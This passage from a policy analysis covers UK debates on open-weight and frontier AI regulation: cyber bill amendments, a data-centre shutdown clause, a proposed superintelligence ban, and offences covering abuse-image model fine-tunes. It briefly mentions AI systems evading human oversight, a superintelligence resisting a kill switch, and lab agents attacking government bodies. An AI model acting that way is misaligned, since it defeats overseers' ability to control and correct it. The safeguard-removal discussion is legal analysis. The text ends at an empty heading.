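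The pressure grew in September. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had heard Narayan's defence of the doctrine in February, called for legislation covering "the entire AI supply chain and its lifecycle". Legislation that followed that wording literally would apply to publishers of open-weight models. There were also reports that agents from American laboratories had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly.

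At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other material without permission, the owners can sue, but that is different from a ban on training.

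Narayan's argument has another weakness when applied to open models. It was about what companies could build in Britain, but most of the risk from open weights comes from models that people can bring into the country. Even a complete ban on training in Britain would not stop people there from downloading a model trained elsewhere. Breese's account of the court case between Getty Images, a photo agency, and Stability AI, which makes open image generators, shows how much location matters. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain.

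### The speech and statement of 12 October

Narayan addressed that problem in his speech at Imperial College London a few days later, saying it was "impossible to be an isolated island" because developers were openly distributing ever more capable models. This was his plainest remark about open distribution during the autumn's argument over frontier AI, but it is easy to read too much into it.

He used open models as an example of a challenge that crosses borders, and concluded that Britain should work through the G20, where AISI would help to shape technical standards. He did not say that developers should stop publishing powerful models, or that Britain should try to stop them. Nor did he repeat his praise for open source from London Tech Week in June, when he had presented open models to the technology industry as a national strength. In October he presented them as a reason why Britain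 could not protect itself alone. The two positions are compatible, since he may have had small tools in mind in June and frontier models in October, but he did not tell either audience how to distinguish the two.

The rest of his speech suggests why he might prefer to strengthen institutions before passing laws. He described the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, he said, but they "achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them". He saw AISI as part of the answer for AI. The comparison supports his case for expertise, but the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, while AISI needs companies' permission to examine their unreleased models.

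Narayan did not mention open models in his written statement to Parliament on the same day. Most of its measures concern defence. He said government experts had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments, and that ministers would urgently extend the programme. Officials were also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

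Better cyber defences protect against attackers using either open or closed models, which makes them attractive to a government that cannot recall a model's weights once they are published. A department that fixes a flaw in its software is safer from everyone who might exploit it, including a hacker using a downloaded model whose developer has never spoken to AISI. These measures also place no burden on the developers of open models. But they do much less to prevent fraud or to stop models from helping someone make a biological weapon, because the government cannot address those risks by fixing its own software.

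The statement also covered verification, or checking developers' claims about how they built and operate their systems. Narayan said British expertise in computer hardware might help. An examiner could in principle verify how a company trained an open-weight model just as well as a closed one, because the training happens on the company's own machines. Verifying how people operate the model is far harder once the weights are public.

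In the accompanying Cabinet Office press release, ministers said one of their concerns was "AI loss of control risk", the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight. They planned to address it partly by strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords.

### The amendment to the cyber bill

The bill extends existing rules that require organisations such as hospitals and energy companies to protect their computer systems. It adds data centres, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and suppliers that regulators designate as "critical", according to *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith. Critical suppliers, which might include companies that provide diagnostics to hospitals or chemicals for treating water, would have to meet minimum security standards (Think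 Digital Partners, *new cyber bill aims to keep the lights on*, 2025).

The bill was not mainly about AI, and how it applied to AI was unclear. By mid-August, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, had tabled an amendment to find out whether one of the bill's definitions covered large language models (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

In his October statement, Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could improve protection against AI cyber risks and loss of control, for instance through ways to identify and report near misses. He promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment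 was meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Ministers would then consult industry and write the detailed rules in secondary legislation, which they make under powers in an Act and which Parliament can rarely amend.

Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, described a much larger change in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for the website UnHerd. Smith wrote that the new clause would give the government broad discretion over AI companies anywhere in the world, including powers to inspect them, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that did not comply.

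Both descriptions may be right. To learn why an American company's agent attacked a British hospital, investigators might well need to inspect the company, run their own tests and penalise a refusal to cooperate. A power wide enough for that could also allow routine testing of models that had caused no incident. How far ministers went would depend largely on the secondary legislation. Smith was arguing against the clause and probably interpreted it as broadly as possible, but a future minister could do the same.

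#### Could it reach an open-weight developer?

Smith thought that if an energy company or data centre used an open-weight model, or a system built on one, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. Being small might not exempt a developer. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026) records Narayan telling MPs in February that size was an imperfect guide to risk and that smaller providers could also count as critical suppliers. He was speaking about technology businesses in general, eight months before the AI amendment.

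Much depends on what counts as supply. A developer that publishes a model and also runs it for an energy company under contract is a supplier in the ordinary sense. A British software firm that builds a product on the model and sells it to a hospital is clearly a supplier too, but the original developer may not know that the hospital exists. If the energy company downloads the weights from Hugging Face instead, the developer has no contract with it and receives no money. Smith's interpretation requires publishing a model online to count as supply. Regulators might accept that for a model that half the electricity grid relied on, but they would have more trouble justifying it for a university group whose model somebody happened to use.

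A designated developer could give regulators information about the model, test it again and warn users about flaws. It could not repair copies already in use, so a hospital or energy company using the model would have to install any fix itself. A developer that wanted to avoid these duties might change its licence to forbid essential services in Britain from using its models. Hospitals would probably obey the licence, but it would not stop criminals from using the models.

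Even on Smith's interpretation, the clause would not create a general licensing requirement for publishing weights. A developer would come under the rules because an essential service used its model, usually after the model had been published. The closest equivalent to pre-release testing would be ordering a developer already designated because of one model to test its next model before publishing it. In that case, the bill would have extended regulation from the use of models to their developers, without Parliament openly debating whether developers should be free to publish.

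The bill's reporting duties may matter more for open models than its powers over developers. A regulated organisation would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and give a fuller account within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The duty would also cover significant incidents that compromised a system's security without interrupting its service. If a data centre's own copy of an open model caused such an incident, the data centre would have to report it whether or not the developer had been designated. The developer of a closed model can often see what has gone wrong, but with an open model the government may find out only from users' reports.

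#### Objections and progress

Smith objected mainly to the lack of scrutiny and the possible loss of access to foreign models. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. More regulation could raise the British figure. The objection about access is stronger for closed models than for open ones, which British users could still download even if the licence excluded them.

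Smith, who expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the clause, complained that the government had introduced it at the last main stage for amendments. MPs had at least a formal opportunity later, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. But debates at that stage are usually short and leave little time to work out whether a word like "supplier" covers someone who has uploaded a file.

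The bill had not become law by early December. Business Quarter reported that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued publicly against making independent testing of frontier models a legal requirement. If Smith has interpreted the clause correctly, the government was close to obtaining a power to demand something very similar.

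## The case for binding limits on the most capable models

Parliamentarians who want binding limits on powerful AI usually talk about superintelligence and rarely mention open weights. But their reasons for distrusting voluntary rules also apply to open models, and some of the laws they propose would affect people who publish or modify weights.

### Why they distrust voluntary testing

AISI needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, so it could lose access if a launch is running late, a rival has stopped cooperating or a developer's own government objects. Even a developer that cooperates fully can ignore a bad result. In a Lords debate on 29 January 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones complained that the institute had "advisory powers only" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

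Competition makes companies' goodwill less reliable. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, the Labour peer who opened that debate, said each AI company felt compelled to move faster because its competitors were doing so. A company that holds back a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that does not. A law that binds all of them removes this risk, so a careful company could have reason to welcome it. Hunt noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

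A British law would bind companies only in Britain, and they might respond by withholding their models there, as Jonathan Reynolds feared in December. Supporters of a law can answer that a company willing to leave the British market to avoid an examination could never have been relied on to volunteer for one. That is fair if the company has something to hide, but another company might stay away simply because the examination was slow.

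The argument from irreversible harm is stronger. Waiting for evidence, as ministers have done since 2023, makes sense when a government can correct its mistakes. If the first convincing evidence is a catastrophe, it arrives too late. Wrongly delaying a safe model also does damage, since a start-up may run out of money or a hospital may go without a useful tool, but most users would only have to wait a few months.

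Peers made this argument about superintelligence, which might resist being switched off, though that prediction is contested. The argument arguably applies better to open-weight models, because nobody disputes that a developer cannot recall a file once people have copied it. People disagree about whether any particular model is dangerous enough for this to matter.

Supporters also argue that AI developers should have to show that their products are safe, as companies in other dangerous industries do. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, told the January debate that even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe would be "unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry". But general-purpose models are harder to test than products such as medicines. A drug trial measures whether a medicine treats a particular illness without doing too much harm, while a general-purpose model has countless uses and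 examiners have no agreed test of its safety. Supporters could reply that if nobody can test a product properly, the company should not sell it yet. That rule would be harsh for the thousands of small models on Hugging Face, but more reasonable for the handful at the frontier.

Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, offered a more useful precedent in an earlier debate, on 8 January (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the early 1980s, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not experiment on human embryos more than 14 days old. At the time, embryos could survive in the laboratory for only a couple of days. The limit therefore barely constrained researchers when the committee proposed it, and it has lasted for 40 years.

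A capability threshold set above today's models would have the same attraction. But measuring what a model can do is much harder than counting days, and AI developers might reach the limit in months. Harding proposed a commission to decide what AI ought to do, but no particular threshold.

### The January debates in the Lords

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, secured the debate of 8 January after the head of MI5 warned of AI systems that might evade human control. He wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. Three weeks later, Hunt asked what plans ministers had for an international moratorium. Both men thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support.

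No speaker in either debate discussed open-weight models. Hunt came closest when he congratulated the government on its Meta-funded fellowship for building "open-source tools". He was praising software for everyday tasks, and he then turned to the dangers of superintelligence without connecting the two.

Lord Tarassenko wanted ministers to consult on legally compelling companies to "open up their models for safety testing", and Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, favoured "opening up the models" to check that they shared human aims. Both wanted examiners to see inside the models, which a developer can allow without publishing anything, so their remarks do not address open-weight release. Viscount Camrose, who had faced the difficult question of open source as a minister in 2023, spoke on 8 January about the need for an agreed definition of human-level AI and for global standards,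 but did not return to open models.

Nearly all the peers were worried, but they disagreed about a moratorium. Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international rules "our only hope". Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the Trump administration would obstruct it. She wanted companies to report to the government on their research and how they used AI. Tarassenko thought a moratorium unenforceable and preferred to consider giving AISI a basis in law. Lord Patel, a crossbencher, also doubted that moratoriums would work, and mentioned the medical discoveries AI might bring. Markham feared that a one-sided pause would help North Korea or al-Qaeda develop the most capable models first.

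Some of these arguments apply differently to models with published weights. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, noted that advanced AI depended on scarce chips in very large data centres, which gave governments a few places to monitor and control it. This is true of training a frontier model, but much less true of running or fine-tuning one already published. Markham's fear of rogue states could justify tight limits on publication, since a published model spares a hostile group the expense of training its own. Baroness Kidron, by contrast, worried about British dependence on foreign AI in infrastructure that "the state can neither inspect nor exit", a problem that an open model would ease because officials could run it themselves. None of the three drew these conclusions, so their arguments are not evidence that they support or oppose restrictions on open models.

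The ministers who replied defended the existing system. On 8 January, Lord Leong said that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Clement-Jones asked whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong answered that AI had several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which layers to regulate. He personally doubted that a single AI bill could cover everything. On 29 January, Baroness Lloyd said that close collaboration with the laboratories was "the best way to proceed" and declined to speculate about legislation.

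Ministers gave much the same answer in the Commons. Westminster Brief reports that an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were insufficient, given warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks. The minister pointed to rules that apply at the point of use and to new powers over unregulated chatbots.

### A power to shut down data centres

Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, NC12, that would have given ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Computer Weekly called it an AI "kill switch". *Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026) lists 11 other sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. They ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Sir Desmond Swayne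 on the Conservative right.

Under the clause, a minister could use the power only with reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer systems, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption of essential services. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed premises or turned off systems themselves, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation.

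NC12 would have treated open and closed models alike. If a British data centre offered an open-weight model to a large number of people or to essential services, ministers could order it to stop. The clause covered failures that came about "through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so it could apply to a criminal misusing a model as well as to a model acting on its own. But it placed no duty on whoever published the weights and did not require anyone to test a model before release. Its standing duties fell on data centre operators, who would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. It would not cover a copy of a model on somebody's own computer.

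Sobel's reasoning fits this design. When MPs debated the clause on 16 June 2026, he argued that having data centres in Britain allowed the government to regulate them, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). He was trying to control AI through data centres because officials can locate them.

Another new clause in the same debate, NC16, would have required a digital sovereignty strategy, including an assessment of how open source software could make important systems more secure and ways to use more of it. It used the Open Source Initiative's strict definition of open source. The clause was about software in general, but it shows that the security debate also included the view that openness can protect systems.

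The government had a large majority to vote down changes it did not want. MPs rejected a separate proposal, for a digital sovereignty strategy, by 255 votes to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). NC12 did not make it into the bill either, and in July Sobel urged the Lords to take up the clause.

The idea of an emergency shutdown already had some support. In January, Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do, and Markham wanted research into kill switches that Britain could offer to the world. In September, peers called for an emergency shutdown power. The government's closest response was its own amendment of 19 October, but Smith, a critic of the amendment, described powers of inspection, testing and sanctions. Those powers would reach further into a developer's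 work than NC12, but would not give ministers the shutdown power that Sobel wanted.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel considered the kill switch a limited measure because a superintelligent system might prevent anyone from using it. On 8 September he therefore introduced a bill to stop people from building such a system. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it as a ten-minute rule motion, which lets a backbencher speak briefly for a new bill. ControlAI had drafted the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

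Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Sobel described superintelligence in his speech as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The phrase describes a system escaping its developer's control, which is a different problem from a person downloading a model and misusing it.

ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A system would not have to outperform people at most tasks to qualify. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed one in Britain could face life imprisonment, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

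The bill would also restrict much weaker systems. It lists four "precursor skills" that might bring superintelligence closer: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. Deliberately and materially improving one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, even if the work was meant to be beneficial. A British security firm that trained an AI agent to break into networks so that its clients could fix their weaknesses might therefore be committing a very serious crime. Substantially automating AI research would also be an offence.

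#### What the bill would do to published weights

The draft has no clause on publishing weights, but several of its general clauses could affect open models.

The bill would require ministers to write regulations on the precautions developers must take when fine-tuning a model, as well as when first training it. Someone in Britain who downloaded an open model and trained it to be better at hacking autonomously could be prosecuted like a developer who had trained one from scratch. A law firm that fine-tuned the same model on its contracts should face few demands, because the bill requires the burden to be proportionate to the risk.

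The position of a British developer that published a capable model would be less certain. The bill would punish recklessly "facilitating" the development of superintelligence, and a court would presume a substantial risk if the developer's activities were "materially connected with" an improvement in a precursor skill. If a stranger fine-tuned the published model to be much better at hacking, a prosecutor could argue that publication was connected with the improvement and that the developer had not given the risk due consideration. The developer would reply that it had trained the model for something else and that the stranger was responsible. The bill does not make clear which argument should succeed, so a cautious developer might well keep its weights closed.

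Emergency directions would give ministers the most direct control. If a precursor skill in a developer's model was approaching a level that endangered national security, a minister could order the developer to stop or change its activities, or to take other necessary and proportionate steps, for up to six months at a time. The minister could do this even if the developer had broken no law. This power seems wide enough to forbid publication of the model. Both this power and the bill's requirement that courts order the destruction of an illegal system's weights, including every copy, would work far better before a release than after one.

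All these offences would apply only to activities that took place substantially in Britain. Meta or DeepSeek could train and publish a model entirely abroad without committing an offence, and people in Britain could still download it. The restrictions would therefore fall mainly on British developers, few of whom build frontier models, and on British users who modify foreign models. The bill would address activity abroad through diplomacy, by requiring the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least every six months.

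Parts of the draft would need more work before it could become law. For example, the section on penalties for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection. The draft would also give the powers to the home secretary, although the Cabinet Office is now responsible for AI strategy and AISI.

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, saying that a ban was not the "right approach". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were still exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The bill had almost no chance of passing without government support. *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (MLex, 2026) said that MPs often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue. Sobel seemed to have modest expectations. In July he wrote that the bill might not deliver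 an international agreement on its own but would compel the government to "reckon with the threats".

### The human rights committee's alternative

Six days after Sobel's speech, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. The committee wanted rules for AI in general, much as Lord Holmes had in a debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), whereas Sobel wanted to ban one kind of system.

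The committee's proposal could matter more than Sobel's for ordinary open models, because the committee wanted the law to cover the supply chain, and a developer that publishes weights is often at the start of it. If a British hospital used a product built on a Meta model, the law could require Meta to document the model's risks or test it for discrimination.

Such duties need not prevent publication. A large developer could fairly easily meet a requirement to explain how it trained a model, and a regulator could exempt small developers. But an open-weight developer cannot monitor how people use its model, so it could not meet a duty to do so. The call for a law covering the whole supply chain leaves the choice of duties to whoever drafts the bill.

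Ministers gave the committee little encouragement. Remarks by Narayan at the Labour conference and by Reynolds in December made a comprehensive AI bill look unlikely, though they did not rule out every duty on developers.

### Where superintelligence and open weights meet

A politician can support a ban on superintelligence without having an opinion about today's open models. The ban is meant to stop companies from building a system that nobody could control, which would be dangerous even if its weights never left the laboratory. The question about today's open models is what people might do with them. Hunt could therefore welcome open source tools and ask for a moratorium in the same speech without contradicting himself. Somebody could even favour both a ban and open models because they distrust the few companies racing to build superintelligence.

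ControlAI's list of supporters is therefore limited evidence of support for restricting open-weight models. Clement-Jones put the number of parliamentarians backing its campaign at more than 100 in January. By July it was over 125, according to Sobel's PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, a substantial group but less than a tenth of the combined membership of the Commons and Lords. Sobel wrote that they recognised superintelligence as a security threat and supported "binding regulations on the most powerful AI". Such regulations would cover an open model if it was powerful enough, but the supporters did not specifically endorse a limit on publication. The same is true of the more than 60 politicians who signed a letter, coordinated by the campaign group PauseAI UK (2026), about AI companies' voluntary safety commitments.

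The two questions become harder to separate as open models improve. A ban on developing superintelligence is easiest to enforce when only a few companies can come close to building it. Each strong open model gives many more people a starting point, and continuing its training takes far less computing power than training a new one. Officials who watch for enormous data centres, as Goldsmith suggested, could miss people doing this.

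Supporters of a ban would then have to decide how far below the prohibited level a model must be before its weights can be published. A closed model just below that level stays with a company that inspectors can visit, but if the company publishes the weights, someone else might fine-tune the model past the level. The limit on publication would therefore probably have to be lower than the limit on development. Lowering it further would leave more room for later improvement, but would also keep more of the useful models from the start-ups and universities that rely on open weights.

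## Bans on AI models made to produce sexual abuse images

Ministers have mostly declined to regulate AI models themselves but have made an exception for tools built to produce sexual abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* outlaws AI models made to generate child sexual abuse images. It also outlaws nudification tools, which produce fake intimate pictures of people. A person can commit either offence just by uploading a file of model weights.

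### The part open models played

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to get them removed, linked the problem to open models early on. In November 2023 it told parliamentarians in its *King's Speech debate briefing* (2023) that offenders had used one image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make all or almost all of the AI abuse images the charity had found. The IWF attributed this to the model being open source, which let people run it on their own computers without restrictions on what they asked for. Around the same time, Stability AI, the company behind the model, told the Lords committee that openness was good for competition.

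Many offenders also alter the models. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes them fine-tuning off-the-shelf models on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of one particular child, and selling the results for significant profits. This can happen without the original developer's knowledge.

Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, explained the consequences to the MPs examining the bill on 27 March 2025. The IWF's *AI giving offenders ‘DIY child sexual abuse’ tool* (2025) describes one case in which the charity found 128 models, each trained on a different victim. Some of the victims were adults by then, and offenders were still producing new images of them as children. British law already prohibited the images, whether or not AI had made them, but because a model is not an image, people could legally share the models and the guides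 to using them. Sexton hoped the new clauses would let the IWF get both taken down. He also thought some people committed offences online because they were unsure what was legal.

The IWF's account of the session mentions no request to limit general-purpose open models. In its *Criminal Justice Bill briefing* (2023), the charity asked for a ban on guides to making AI abuse images, and the 2026 act includes one. After Sexton gave evidence, the IWF said it would keep pressing for "safety-by-design" rules in the AI bill that Labour had promised.

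The amount of AI-generated abuse material the IWF finds has since risen quickly. It found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before, according to the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026). Nearly two thirds were in the most severe legal category. Images of children under two rose from 5 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, according to DSIT's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The IWF (2026) found more AI abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

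These figures show that the problem is growing, but they count pictures and videos without separating out those made with open models. The IWF has also traced some images to chatbot platforms, so its 2023 finding about a single open model may no longer hold.

Ministers have not always been careful with the numbers. In April 2025, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a junior minister, told the Lords about a "harrowing increase" in AI-generated abuse images, then cited over 424,000 reports in 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That figure covered suspected abuse images of every kind. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation counted 8,029 realistic AI images and videos. It confirmed 311,610 reports of abuse material in total that year, and each report was a web page that could contain many images. AI images were therefore probably a small share of what it found.

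### What the two offences cover

| | Child abuse image generators | Nudification tools |
|---|---|---|
| Banned conduct | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply |
| Test | The tool was made or adapted for use in creating the images | A reasonable person would think someone made, adapted or supplied it for that use |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
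| Status | Not in force in late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

Both offences apply to any "thing", which includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". A file of weights clearly qualifies. A small file of adjustments that a user applies to a separately downloaded model seems to qualify too.

The offence on child abuse image generators is the stricter of the two bans because it also covers possession, so police could arrest somebody who had downloaded such a model and not yet used it. A person who received the model without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. So does a person who possessed or supplied it without knowing, or having cause to suspect, what it was. The accused has to prove either defence. Scotland and Northern Ireland have close equivalents of the offence.

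The nudification offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, does not cover possession. It has its own defence for people who can prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent others from using the tool to make intimate images of someone without their consent.

Ministers decide when most parts of the act take effect, and they started the ban on tools that undress adults before the ban on tools that generate images of child abuse. The nudification offence took effect in June, as part of what the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act what police forces need to know now* calls a first tranche of provisions. The Home Office gave police guidance on the offence on 15 October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). In late August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed the child abuse offences, including the one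 on guides, as not in force, though ministers may have started them since.

### Purpose, use and capability

A government can define a forbidden model by what its maker intended, what people do with it, or what it can do. The offence on child abuse images depends mainly on the maker's intent. A prosecutor must show that somebody made or adapted the model for use in creating the images or "facilitating" their creation, but not that the model has ever produced one. A model that could produce them is legal if its developer built it for something else.

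The nudification offence also depends on purpose, but the court decides purpose by asking what a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances. A company could not avoid liability simply by calling its undressing app a photo editor. A prosecutor could cite the advertising and the training images as evidence of purpose. The model's abilities are not themselves the offence, but they would probably count as evidence too, since a tool that does little except undress people was presumably built for that.

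The two offences also apply differently to unaltered models. Someone who posts a link to an ordinary image model on a forum and recommends it for making fake nude images of colleagues could commit the nudification offence, because the law covers supplying something "for use as" such a tool. Recommending the same model for making child abuse images would probably not be a generator offence, because nobody had made or adapted the model for that purpose. Prosecutors would have to rely on other laws, such as the ban on possessing guides.

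### A lawful model that a user alters

A British company could train a general image model for advertisers and publish the weights. A man could then download the model, fine-tune it on abuse images, upload the new version to a hosting site and sell it there to another man.

Once the offence is in force, the first man commits it three times, by adapting the model, possessing it and supplying it. The buyer is guilty of possession. He asked for the model and knew what it was, so neither defence for innocent possession would apply to him.

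A hosting site is not liable if it did not know what a file was when a user uploaded it, and removed it promptly after finding out. In effect, the site must act on reports but does not have to check every model in advance.

The advertising company is very probably not liable, because it made its model for advertisers and the altered version is a separate model made by somebody else. Even if the company had read in the news that offenders were altering its model, it would still have built the model for advertisers. The factsheet says more directly that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

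That assurance is slightly too broad. The factsheet lists adapting, possessing and supplying a generator but leaves out making one, which the act also prohibits, and a court would apply the act rather than the factsheet. A developer who trained a model from scratch to produce abuse images would be guilty, as would company directors who consented. The act has no exemption for AI developers as a group, but its purpose test protects ordinary ones.

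The result is less clear if a hobbyist removes the advertising model's safeguards and publishes an "uncensored" version without mentioning children. The hobbyist has adapted the model, and a prosecutor might argue that this facilitated the creation of abuse images. The hobbyist would reply that the purpose was legal adult material. The hobbyist wins on the more natural reading of the law, unless there is other evidence, such as the choice of training pictures or messages to buyers. This uncertainty matters for open models in general because people often remove safeguards for reasons unrelated to abuse.

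Finally, a user might ask the unmodified advertising model for illegal images. If it produces them, the user has broken the older law on images, but nobody has committed the new offence. The IWF has evidence of this gap. Its analysts saw an offender on a dark web forum marvelling at how "uncensored" one model was and looking forward to the fine-tuned versions.

### Developers and authorised testing

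Ministers seem to have considered a wider offence than the one Parliament passed, which is aimed at people who alter the models. Before the bill appeared, government sources told PoliticsHome that ministers were looking at an offence for technology firms that enable the creation of abuse images, and wanted to close a loophole that protected AI firms from prosecution (PoliticsHome's *Crime And Policing Bill Expected To Criminalise AI Models*).

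The nudification offence came closer to that early idea. Valerie Vaz, a Labour MP, welcomed it in April 2026 because it "criminalises the developers making and supplying these tools" (Vaz (2026)). She meant developers of nudification tools, not of general image models. Still, the "all reasonable steps" defence could cause trouble for an open-weight developer whose product was close to being a nudification tool. The developer can remove nude pictures from the training data and build in refusals, but users can undo much of that. The act does not make clear whether "all reasonable steps" could include keeping the weights closed.

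Legitimate developers had a more immediate problem with testing, because a company that checked whether its model could produce child abuse images risked committing a crime if the model did so. In November 2025 the government therefore proposed to authorise selected organisations, including AI developers and child protection bodies, to run such tests, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Child sexual abuse imagery produced by AI*. The factsheet describes a related power for ministers to let organisations possess abuse image generators in order to study them.

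These tests measure what a model can do, and they apply to general-purpose models that nobody designed for abuse. But the government made them optional, so a developer can decline to test, or publish the weights after a bad result, without breaking this law.

The IWF welcomed the change and in March 2026 went much further, asking for an AI bill that would require tests before release to ensure that AI systems "cannot be adapted" to generate abuse images. This demand, made publicly a year after Sexton's evidence to MPs, did not single out open models, but it would affect them most. A closed developer can refuse to let customers fine-tune its model on abuse images, while an open-weight developer would have to show that no amount of retraining by strangers could make its model produce them. Few open image generators could pass if examiners took "cannot be adapted" literally, though a regulator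 might accept evidence that adapting the model was difficult.

### How far the parties agreed

Pressure for a change in the law began in 2023, when the IWF lobbied over the Conservative government's Criminal Justice Bill. Yvette Cooper, the Labour home secretary, announced the new offences in February 2025. When the Lords first debated the Crime and Policing Bill in full, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson thanked the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats for their "broad support", with "some caveats from both" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

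Hanson was describing a very large bill that also dealt with shop theft and assaults on shop workers, so his remark is weak evidence about the AI clauses in particular. The later Lords debate of 2 March 2026 is somewhat better evidence. By then the government was making only "minor drafting changes" to the offences on image generators and guides, and the minister said the policy behind them had not changed (Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026)). If these clauses had faced heavy opposition, the government would probably have made larger concessions.

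Politicians agreed on the ban easily because it has almost no effect on legitimate businesses. No start-up or university needs a model trained to produce child abuse images, so politicians could support the ban without deciding how much innovation to give up for safety. They could also treat it as ordinary criminal law. The government presented the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* as part of its Safer Streets Mission, alongside measures on antisocial behaviour and retail crime.

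A limit on capability would force them to make that decision. It would apply to the advertising company as well as to the man who altered its model, and the company could fairly complain that it had done nothing wrong. An MP who voted for the 2026 act could consistently accept such a limit for the sake of children's safety or reject it as unfair to honest developers.

Banning models by their purpose would also be much less useful against some of the other dangers that worry ministers. Offenders who make abuse images have often trained a model on such images, which leaves evidence of their purpose in the altered model. But a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers might have learned to do so from ordinary programming work. If the attacker used it unaltered, the attack would be a crime, but a law modelled on these offences would not make the model itself illegal.

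## Dependence on Chinese and American models

British politicians have national security reasons both to welcome open-weight models and to avoid them. Britain gets the strongest closed models from American companies, and in 2026 the US government interrupted that supply. No government can take back a model that British users have already downloaded, but many of the best open models come from China, which some politicians trust even less as a supplier.

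### Questions about cheap and Chinese models

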